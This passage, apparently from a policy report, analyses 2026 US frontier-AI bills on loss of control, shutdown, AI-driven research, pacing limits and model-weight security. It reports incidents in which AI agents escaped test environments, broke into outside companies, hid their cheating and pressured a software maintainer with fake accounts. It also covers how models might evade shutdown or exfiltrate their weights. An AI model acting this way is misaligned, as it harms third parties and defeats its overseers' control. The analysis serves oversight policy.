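or about 2% of 10^26. Biology models can be small because they learn one subject from very informative data. Meanwhile, OpenAI reports that an internal general-purpose model matches or beats specialized ones on many protein design tasks. The Act could therefore regulate a skill in OpenAI's model and ignore the same skill in a small model that anyone can download.

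Biden's 2023 order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which Evo 2 exceeds about twentyfold. Congress could restore that threshold, but computation is an even worse guide to danger in biology than elsewhere, since a small model trained on viruses that infect people may be more dangerous than a large one trained on plants. It would be better to base the requirements on the training data. Congress could then require a university that trained a model on viruses that infect people to assess the risks before releasing the weights, without imposing the Act's yearly audits and registration fees, which were designed for companies spending a billion dollars.

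## Loss of control, internal use and AI-driven AI development

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intent in a way they cannot promptly stop or correct. It can happen without anyone intending harm, whereas refusals, customer checks and DNA screening all work by stopping a person who wants to do harm. When it does, there is no criminal to prosecute or account to close, and the developer may have complied with every rule on misuse.

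The danger can also arise before release. Most product safety rules apply once a company starts selling something, but a frontier model can act on real computers months earlier, while its developer tests it or uses it to write software. During that time the developer has nearly all the evidence about how the model behaves.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). More than a thousand agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) took part. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that they were looking for answers to an assignment. They tried to hide their cheating, and they acknowledged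 to one another that they were violating their instructions, so clearer instructions would probably not have stopped them.

Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached systems at three companies during testing. Common Dreams noted that Meta has also acknowledged a lapse.

Britain's AISI had a similar problem in a July test. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. A model's statements about right and wrong are evidently a poor guide to its behavior.

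Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. But they also produced more statements that they were in a test, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use. AISI had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, so its test is weak evidence about the product customers buy and better evidence about versions run inside a laboratory without those safeguards.

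### Definitions of loss of control

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has the most detailed definition of loss of control. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which a covered system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorized access to the system's own weights.

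The definition depends on the system's goal, but an AI system can use forbidden means to reach a goal its developer intended. OpenAI's agents broke into another company to complete an assignment OpenAI had given them, so OpenAI could argue that they never pursued an unintended goal. The examples suggest that forbidden means should count, and Congress could make this certain by adding a few words.

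The definition is also broad because it sets no minimum level of harm. A customer service system that learned to end conversations quickly instead of solving problems would be pursuing an unintended goal, and its operator might have to report that to the Department of Homeland Security, as it would a break-in or an escape.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 has a separate term, "scheming behavior", for deceiving the people who design or operate a system. The distinction is useful because a model that hides its abilities in a test may not have disobeyed any instruction yet, but its developer can no longer rely on the test. The July FRONTIER Act would make developers report any loss of control but does not define the term.

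### Would the bills have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) presents the Kill Switch Act as a response to the Hugging Face breach and as a way to address future incidents in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue". The models that entered Hugging Face, however, were being tested, and at least one was unreleased.

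The bill excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the whole event took place during a structured test. The government could reply that the break-in happened on Hugging Face's systems, which were not part of the test, and that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. The government's reading makes more sense, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the outcome is uncertain.

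The reporting requirement needs some exclusion for testing. Developers provoke bad behavior to study it, and they might test less if they had to report every instance. The bill could exclude only behavior that stays inside the test environment.

On a strict reading, the bill also leaves out every unreleased model, because it requires $500 million in earnings from a system offered to others. But the duty to be able to stop a system applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity", and an unreleased model can be a covered technology if training it cost enough. A company that qualified through one successful product might therefore owe the duty for its unreleased models too. The Department of Homeland Security could settle the question, because the bill requires it to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that.

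The July FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the breach. Its reporting duty applies whether or not a model has been released, and it does not exclude loss of control during testing. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that three of the Act's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm. A model's deception of its developer is a separate kind of incident. The Act excludes deception only when it occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit such behavior", but it also requires the deception to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which OpenAI could dispute.

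But reporting an incident afterward does not prevent the next one, and the July text from the U.S. House has no specific requirement that developers keep models inside their test environments. Kelley reported in August that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the bill, wanted to add such a requirement (*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

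This gap matters more because these incidents happened during tests, and the bills would lead to more testing. A containment rule could require developers to cut test systems off from the internet unless the test needs it, monitor them continuously, and stop the test automatically if a model leaves its permitted area. The rule should also apply to government testers, since AISI, a government body, ran its test with internet access.

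### Keeping a working means of shutdown

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write a rule requiring covered companies to be able to stop inference (running the model to produce answers or actions), cut off users, suspend risky accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version. Lieu argues that without graduated options, officials can only choose between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world".

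The timetable is odd because companies might have to comply with the mandatory rule three months before the department published its voluntary standards on how to shut systems down, which would be due within 180 days. The list of required abilities also omits training. A model can act on computers during reinforcement learning, so the rule should explicitly require companies to be able to halt a training run.

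The July FRONTIER Act has no such duty. It would let the commerce secretary order a developer to suspend a model, which assumes the developer can do so.

A regulator could test the ability to shut down with unannounced drills. The company would start agents in several data centers, including those of its cloud partners, and an inspector would measure the time until the last one stopped. Minutes matter here. Suppose a thousand agents each take one action every two seconds. If the company needs ten minutes to stop them all, they take

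1,000 × 300 = 300,000 actions

after someone gives the order. Drills should also check whether agents interfere with the shutdown when it would prevent them from finishing a task. By the statistical rule used earlier, 300 drills without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate in such drills was below about 1%. The real rate could be higher if a model behaved well only when it recognized a drill.

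A shutdown system can pass every drill and still fail in an emergency, because someone has to notice the problem first, and OpenAI's agents tried to hide theirs. Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has done. If the maintainer of the software project had accepted Mythos 5's malicious code, the code would have stayed in the project after AISI turned the model off. And a developer cannot stop copies it does not run, such as stolen weights or an open-weight model on someone else's computers.

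The people in charge may also hesitate to shut down a model that hospitals and banks depend on, because doing so could cause more immediate damage than letting it run for another hour while engineers investigate. The bill would have the department consider requiring companies to be able to move such customers to a backup system. That would help a great deal, provided the backup did not run on the same model.

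Developers also need to keep the model from accessing the shutdown system, which is becoming harder as AI does more of the programming. Infobae reported that, according to an October securities filing, Anthropic's Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. A model that can edit the shutdown software could disable it, so the rule should require people to write that software, or at least check it closely, and should deny AI agents the passwords that control it.

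### Rules before training and internal use

The July FRONTIER Act would require no public report on a model that a developer uses only internally. A large developer's framework would cover its decisions on internal use, and the developer would send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks, normally at least every three months. For very large developers, the licensed assessors would also examine internal use.

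A developer could start using a new model internally the day after filing one summary and not report it until the next, three months later. By then, the model might have helped to write its successor. No one outside the company would have to approve this use. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill leaves developers to decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat. The bill also leaves them to decide whether to use such models internally, unless the risk becomes imminent enough for an emergency order.

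Two other proposals would require checks before a model is used internally. Hashim and colleagues say the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment. In June, Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks including loss of control and automated research, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November 30 outline goes further and would require risk assessments before training and before internal use.

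An assessment before training can forecast what the new model might be able to do, based on results from earlier models and the planned amount of computation. It can also establish who has the authority to halt the run and when the developer will pause to test the partly trained model.

A requirement to assess a model before internal use needs to define when internal use begins, because a developer has to run a model to test it. A workable definition might be when the model first gets access to the company's own code, its network or real accounts. Anything earlier would count as testing and fall under the containment rule.

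| Proposal | Training and internal use | AI-driven AI development | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Framework covers decisions on internal use; regular summaries of its risks | No specific rule | U.S. House of Representatives |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Not described in press reports | Disclosure and audits | Lau and colleagues |
| SAFE AI Act | Government tests before internal use | Possible limits on capability growth and minimum human oversight | Hashim and colleagues |
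| Amodei's outline | Risk assessment before training or internal use | Possible wait of 60 to 90 days | Common Dreams |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause on advanced development until a new agency has rules | Permanent ban on developing superintelligence | Sanders and Casar |

### Measuring how much research AI does

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, makes loss of control more dangerous because people have less time to notice a flaw in one model before it shapes the next. It also happens inside companies, where rules on release don't apply.

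Several proposals would start by gathering information on how far AI-driven AI development has gone. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would use disclosure and audits. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would make developers report evidence that a model can speed up AI development by itself, according to the Gladewater Mirror. Reps. George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan have a bipartisan bill to monitor how capable frontier systems are becoming at AI research. Whitesides' office notes in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that laboratories do not always show the public their most advanced systems. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, described a similar framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation.

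Anthropic reported in June on its progress toward recursive self-improvement, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* treated the report as significant. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

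This is a very fast rise, but a regulator could not simply copy the measure, since Anthropic based it on ratings from its own models. The result also depends on what the company counts, so a company that wanted to look cautious could report whichever measure gives the lower number. Suppose AI leads 26 of a laboratory's 100 projects. If those 26 would each take a person one week, and the other 74 would each take ten weeks, AI leads 26% of the projects but only 3.4% of the work (26 of 766 weeks).

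A share of the work is also not a measure of speed. If AI does a share *s* of the work and does it *k* times as fast as people would, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

When *k* is very large, this is close to 1/(1 − s). At 26%, research could go at most about 1.35 times as fast, because people still have to do the other 74%. The limit is 10 times as fast at 90% and 20 times at 95%. The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, and shortages of computing power would lower the real figures. A measurement error of five percentage points moves the limit only from 1.35 to 1.45 at 26% but doubles it at 90%, so regulators would need the most precise measurements when people were doing the least of the work.

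Skeptics might conclude that nobody can regulate recursive self-improvement yet. A policy blueprint from OpenAI would have CAISI measure it. In a related criticism, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on evaluation methods that do not exist yet.

This is a good objection to a strict numerical limit but a weak one to disclosure, because developers already record how much computation each experiment uses, which changes an AI agent wrote, and who approved them. A law could require companies to keep those records in a common format and show them to an auditor. Regulators could then use the data to compare companies and develop better measures.

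### Limits on the pace of development

The SAFE AI Act would go beyond disclosure. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into developing models, and require a specified level of meaningful human oversight. Together, these powers would effectively let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

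The first kind of limit would be hard to apply because measured growth depends on the test. A regulator comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra would see an enormous jump on AISI's Zero Energy network but only slightly more than a doubling on Irregular's hard challenges.

Inputs are easier to count, so CAISI might cap the computing power that AI agents can spend on experiments without a person's approval, although better methods would let companies get more from the same amount. CAISI would also have to define meaningful oversight. An engineer who approves 500 changes in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, which is too little time to oversee them properly.

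The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay is a serious weakness because AI's role in AI development can change substantially in less time than that. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months.

Amodei's outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones. It also calls for independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies, Common Dreams reported. These evaluators could help enforce the wait. Enforcement would otherwise be difficult because an engineer uses the same tool to fix the company's website and to improve its training code.

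The wait would delay the next model by less than the length of the wait. Suppose researchers would need 180 days to build a successor with the new model's help, and that they work half as fast with the old one. During a 90-day wait, they could use the old model to do work that would take 45 days with the new one. The rest would take another 135 days, for a total of 225, so the successor would be finished 45 days later. Even if every new model had to wait before helping to build the next, the company could produce one about every seven and a half months instead of every six.

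Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waits "too fast" and said nothing in the outline would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. The arithmetic mostly supports him. But a wait would also give evaluators time to find a serious flaw before the model influenced its successor. For that purpose, the wait's length matters less than the government's power to extend it if tests go badly. Amodei's outline would let the government block models it judged unsafe.

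Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that case-by-case regulation will fail because nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model might pose later, and that companies would carry on "with a stamp of approval". If they are right, a limit should depend as little as possible on predictions of danger. The project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed in a jurisdiction. Pacing would still require measuring capabilities, but testing what a model can do now is easier than predicting what it will do later.

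Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. The only federal bill the company had supported was its October draft, which contained little of what the outline describes. Bullock suggested writing the outline into a strong bill to see whether Anthropic backs it.

### The ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar think slowing down is not enough. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they summarize a bill that would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, even for internal use. The ban would cover any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Companies that broke it would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

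The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. US policy would be to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

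A ban on development avoids the problem of rules that begin at release, and regulators would not have to determine who did the research. But they would have to decide which systems were too capable, and the words "easily be modified" make this harder. A developer might violate the ban without training anything if another company found a way to make the developer's existing model much more capable.

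The summary gives no fixed length for the pause. An administration that disliked AI could prolong the pause by never finishing the rules, and one that wanted to end it could quickly issue weak rules. Congress could reduce both risks by setting a deadline and minimum requirements. Moonshot's limited success in making Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking suggests that removing dangerous capabilities may also be impossible in practice.

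Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Sanders replied that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not just ease off the gas. They disagree mostly about whether developers can learn to control much more capable systems while building them. The incidents of 2026 are evidence against complacency, but they cannot settle that question, because the companies regained control and can learn from what went wrong.

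### Would limits on pace help foreign rivals?

A US statute would slow American developers more than foreign ones, by an amount that depends on the rule. In the earlier example, a 90-day wait delayed each generation by 45 days. If foreign developers kept their present pace, a six-month American lead would disappear after four generations, or about two and a half years. That delay is not trivial, because open-weight models were already less than a year behind on cyber skills in AISI's tests.

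The estimate is probably too high for foreign developers that learn by copying American models, because slower American progress would slow them too. A lead is also worth less if the leading system does not stay under control, and an American model that breaks into American companies would give the United States no advantage over China.

An international agreement would be best. The AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has countries coordinate before the United States adopts serious domestic regulation, but the group now thinks it may be good for the United States to regulate first. That seems reasonable for limits that Congress could lift if other countries refused to follow, but a permanent unilateral limit would be much harder to defend.

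The objection is much weaker against shutdown drills, contained testing and records of AI-led research, which would take staff time and perhaps a few days per model. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers who can stop their agents will win customers that their competitors cannot. Congress could require these measures immediately and let the regulator limit the pace of development only once AI-led research passes a set level. Congress would have to define that level using records an auditor can check, because a company's own model should not determine when the limit takes effect.

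## Protecting model weights

Filters, customer checks and shutdown systems work only on the copies of a model that its developer runs. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without these protections and, as with an open-weight model, train out its refusals. Google DeepMind (2025) warned that access to the weights lets people remove most safeguards. A thief could also hand out copies of the stripped model, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, so even a quick arrest might not end the danger.

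### Attackers and defenses

A company has to defend its weights against attackers with different resources and motives. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of research with RAND, counts 38 distinct ways to attack and describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that thieves could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because they lack the chips to compete on price. But a criminal could demand a ransom, and a state might want the model only for its own use.

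Insiders already have access that outside attackers would need to gain. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, recounted a case that became public in 2024, in which a Chinese engineer took more than 500 documents about chip design from Google. AI models may also act as insiders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists as a threat models that try to copy themselves out of the company, although the draft does not yet include defenses specific to this threat.

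The draft's main defense is to keep the weights in isolated enclaves. Only software that the company has tested and signed could run there, critical operations would need two people's approval, and most research would happen elsewhere. Specialized chips would decrypt the weights internally, so an intruder who took over the surrounding computer would get only scrambled data. Current commercial chips fall short of this, and new hardware features take years to develop, so a law could not usefully require them on six months' notice.

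Limits on outgoing data take advantage of the fact that weights are enormous and text is not. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, or 10^12 bytes. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy them in less than three hours. If equipment at the edge of the enclave lets out only 100 kilobytes a second, the same copy takes

10^12 / 10^5 = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

The slower connection can still carry roughly 25,000 tokens of text a second, at about four bytes each. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes upload limits as one of the simplest and most effective defenses, although a thief who compresses the weights can steal them in less time. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their upload limits might make it infeasible for developers to train one model across several distant data centers.

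Staff vetting is more contentious. In April, Sens. Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks asked nine companies how they vet employees and how many Chinese nationals have privileged access to weights, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). Counting Chinese nationals is a crude way to find spies, and a rule based on citizenship would exclude many of the laboratories' best engineers. Thiergart argued that the industry needs a new vetting system because government clearances take too long. But Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough against the strongest attackers without government help.

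Finally, someone has to test the defenses by trying to steal the weights. A company can hire outside testers to do this, but their failure would show little about whether a foreign intelligence agency could succeed. A statute could direct government hackers to attack the most sensitive systems and report the results confidentially to the company and the regulator.

### RAND's five security levels

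Nevo, Karpur and colleagues created the common scale for weight security in a 2024 RAND report. Each level describes the attackers a system can probably stop. The definitions below follow the summary in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
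| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as major intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by the very best of those institutions |

The last two levels differ in how much priority an agency gives to stealing the weights. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues imagine an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

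Few companies publish a security level for themselves. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force that works on SL5 with the industry, personally estimated in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and others much further behind. In April 2026, Google DeepMind raised its standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Anthropic designed its May 2025 security standard to protect against attackers other than states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had made no public security commitments at all.

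Even the companies with published standards were therefore mostly preparing for criminals and insiders. The SL5 task force wants laboratories to be able to reach the top level by 2028 or 2029.

### What the bills require

The House text of the July FRONTIER Act deals with weight security in one line, which requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company uses cybersecurity to protect "nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The line names no security level, so a company could promise SL2 for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and pass its yearly audit by keeping that promise.

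The framework must also explain how the company incorporates widely accepted best practices, which might bring in RAND's scale indirectly. The under secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks could also specify a level, if that power extends that far. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so this part of the Act would not require them to protect their weights. The line also does not cover research secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation can reveal some of these, which makes them harder to protect than a huge file.

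Under Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act, the National Security Agency would review what a model can do. MeriTalk's description mentions no check on how well the company protects the model. If the agency kept its own copies of models, thieves would have another place to steal them from. Congress could avoid this by having officials test models on the developers' systems where possible.

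### Matching security to capability

A better design would require stronger security for more dangerous models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains tiered requirements of this kind, which the company recommends for the whole industry.

| What the model can do | Recommended weight security |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
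| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Roughly SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, including in AI | Roughly SL4, adjusted for the strongest plausible attackers |

Suppose Congress made these levels mandatory, and a company at SL3 planned a model that might reach the second row. The company would need SL4 before training reached that capability, not just before release, because a thief can copy a model as soon as training produces it. If the company expected to reach the capability in nine months but needed eighteen to upgrade its security, it would have to delay that part of the training by nine months. The company could avoid the delay by starting the upgrade earlier, which the law should encourage. The regulator would need to check the company's forecasts, because a company could postpone the expense by predicting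 that its model would be harmless.

The third row looks too low. Anthropic's stated goal there is that stealing weights should not make even attackers backed by top-tier states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. RAND defines SL4 as stopping most of a leading agency's standard operations but not its top-priority ones, and a model that could automate AI research would surely be a top priority. Thiergart and colleagues list a laboratory approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use case for SL5.

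Anthropic does not promise to follow its own tiers of protection if competitors don't do the same. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original 2023 policy included a commitment to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. The company now cites the same collective action problem that Schiff raised about voluntary promises.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, but the company can accept a lower level if it matches the security of similar models elsewhere. If every developer used that exception, all of them could stay at SL2 by citing one another's security. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, saw the same danger when several companies measured risk relative to competitors. A statutory minimum would address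 both problems, at least among companies subject to US law.

### Weight theft and distillation

There is little public evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier developer's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Google (2026) reported in February that it had not observed advanced hacking groups, which are often state-backed, directly attacking frontier models.

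By September, Google's researchers were more worried. They reported that spies and extortion gangs had increasingly targeted proprietary AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. Some gangs stole companies' models and source code and threatened to publish them unless they were paid. The victims included technology, healthcare and media companies, but the article does not identify any of them as a frontier developer.

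The best-documented cases of copying involve distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. This requires no break-in, and the new model contains none of the rival's weights. It has only the safeguards its developer chooses to add.

On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models since 2024. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies also called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson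 called the accusations unfounded, as CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* reported. The "critical core" claim is hard to check because outsiders cannot easily measure how much capability distillation adds, as Just Security notes.

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favors slowing AI development, went further in November, calling it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing weights and suggesting that Congress make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models. He offered no evidence of theft. The distillation campaigns are, if anything, weak evidence against it, since a company that had Claude's weights would have little need to query Claude through thousands of fake accounts. But an intelligence agency might keep stolen weights to itself, and a skilled thief might leave no trace. Congress does not need to establish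 whether weights have been stolen before it acts, because the companies' own standards suggest that a determined state could steal them.

Secure enclaves would not stop distillation, because it uses the answers that a public service has to give its customers. CNN reported Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese laboratories held 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy engineer might reach. Developers therefore have to look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and identity checks would help. The July FRONTIER Act's line on weight security would not require either measure, since distillation transfers no weights.

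Distilling a model requires access to its outputs, so a rival cannot distill a powerful model that a company keeps for internal use. Stealing the weights may be the only way to copy it, which is why weight security matters most for models that are not released to the public.

### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get them without stealing them. If someone discovers a month later that the model can help make a weapon, the developer can remove the download page but cannot retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

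The July FRONTIER Act would not ordinarily prevent such a release, because its security requirement covers only nonpublic weights. The Act lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification, which can trigger a new public report. The government could block the release with an emergency order if it found an imminent catastrophic risk in time, but an order issued after the release would do very little.

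Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where most leading developers publish the weights of their best models. Rodriguez estimates in *China's AI runs on American chips* that China's best models are about six and a half months behind America's. A US statute could restrict American websites that host these models and American companies that sell access to them, but anyone could still download the weights from a server abroad. MeriTalk reported that Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. This might protect government data, but criminals could still get the models.

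Supporters of openness argue that restrictions would mostly hurt legitimate users. ORF Middle East points out that an organization can run an open model on its own machines, which keeps sensitive material in-house and costs far less than a leading private model. Hugging Face benefited from this when it used a Chinese open model to contain July's breach. The House Select Committee on China wants the United States to have its own open-weight strategy, so that American companies and defenders don't have to choose between Chinese models and expensive or restricted American ones. A ban on American releases would make that choice harder and leave the Chinese models available.

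But attackers also value privacy. Google suspects that a China-linked espionage group ran an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had already breached, where outsiders were less likely to notice (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*). And even if a similar foreign model is expected in six months, that is a poor reason to publish one today, because defenders can use the delay.

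Congress could permit some releases of frontier model weights and block others. Before publishing the weights, a developer would have to test the model as an attacker would use it, with the refusals removed and with extra training on dangerous material. If the altered model were more dangerous than any already available for download, the developer should have to wait, even if the difference looked small, since small increases add up. Otherwise, blocking the release would achieve little.

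## Testing, approval and independent verification

A developer will usually report that it has tested its model properly and secured the weights, but someone else has to verify this. The July FRONTIER Act would rely on private assessors, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Rep. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

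| Method and proposal | What the checker sees | When | What a bad result triggers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment (FRONTIER Act) | Everything the company has | By release; roughly every three months for internal use | Whatever the company's own framework prescribes | U.S. House of Representatives |
| Compliance audit (FRONTIER Act) | Records, staff and systems needed to judge compliance | Yearly | A published finding, and possibly a civil penalty | U.S. House of Representatives |
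| Licensed private verifier (FRONTIER Act) | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | Recommended fixes; a referral to the commerce secretary if the risk is imminent | U.S. House of Representatives |
| National Security Agency review (American AI Security Act) | The model, and information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans | Before release or after a substantial modification | Recommendations that the developer must generally carry out before release | MeriTalk |
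| Energy Department testing (Hawley–Blumenthal bill) | Code, training data, weights and design, on request | Before release | Evidence for a later federal regime; release depends on taking part | Biometric Update |
| Resident government evaluators (SAFE AI Act) | The model, from inside the company | Before internal use and before release | The commerce secretary may block release | Hashim and colleagues |
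| Approval before release (MONITOR Act) | A private verifier's assessment | Before release | No approval, so no release | Hashim and colleagues |

### Self-assessment and the yearly audit

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else. It has the training records and the computers to run large tests, and it can test the model during training. But it also chooses the tests and decides which results matter.

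Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that drug companies run their own clinical trials too, but under a framework that the Food and Drug Administration set up. Self-testing would be much more trustworthy if a regulator fixed the tests in advance and received every result, including unfavorable ones. Rep. Jayapal's charter framework would instead have executives sign safety certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury, Broadband Breakfast reported. That would deter lying, but an executive could still honestly certify the results of a weak test.

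The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit checks only whether a large developer followed its own framework. If the framework requires 40 hours of expert testing before each release, the auditor finds out whether the 40 hours took place, not whether 40 hours is enough. (Illinois will require compliance audits too, starting in 2028, as Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, notes.)

The July text has sensible rules on independence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may pay the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records, although the developer can forbid copying and note-taking. The final report describes any material departures from the framework and the developer's reasons for them. Because the Act would require a large developer to follow its framework, the report could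 also be used as evidence in a penalty case.

Still, a yearly audit can leave a violation undetected for months. An auditor might discover in December that the company skipped its tests on a model released in January. By then, customers may have moved on to a newer model.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

Only very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, which would apply the Act's benefit-risk standard. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology put the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five, so the requirement might cover about that many companies.

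To apply for a license, an organization must send the under secretary of commerce a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, how it would keep them up to date, and how it would prescribe fixes and check that companies made them. It must also name any subcontractors and show that the people doing the work are qualified.

The under secretary can license a verifier only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to "ensure" that assessed models meet the standard. No honest expert could promise that with today's methods, so an official who took "ensure" literally would license nobody. The companies' duty to hire a verifier starts only after the first license is granted, so a hostile under secretary could stop the whole system by rejecting every application. Congress should set a deadline for the first license and have government testers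 do the work if nobody qualifies by then.

The finding on independence is also awkward because it concerns the whole industry, not just the client, yet a verifier's income would come largely from AI companies. The Act leaves conflict-of-interest rules to the under secretary. Its ban on tying pay to results covers the yearly auditor but does not appear in the section on verifiers, even though they would be more tempted to reach a favorable result.

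Once hired, the verifier can demand timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models the company uses only internally. The company may impose security rules if they are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. If a restriction materially limits the assessment, the verifier must describe it in the report.

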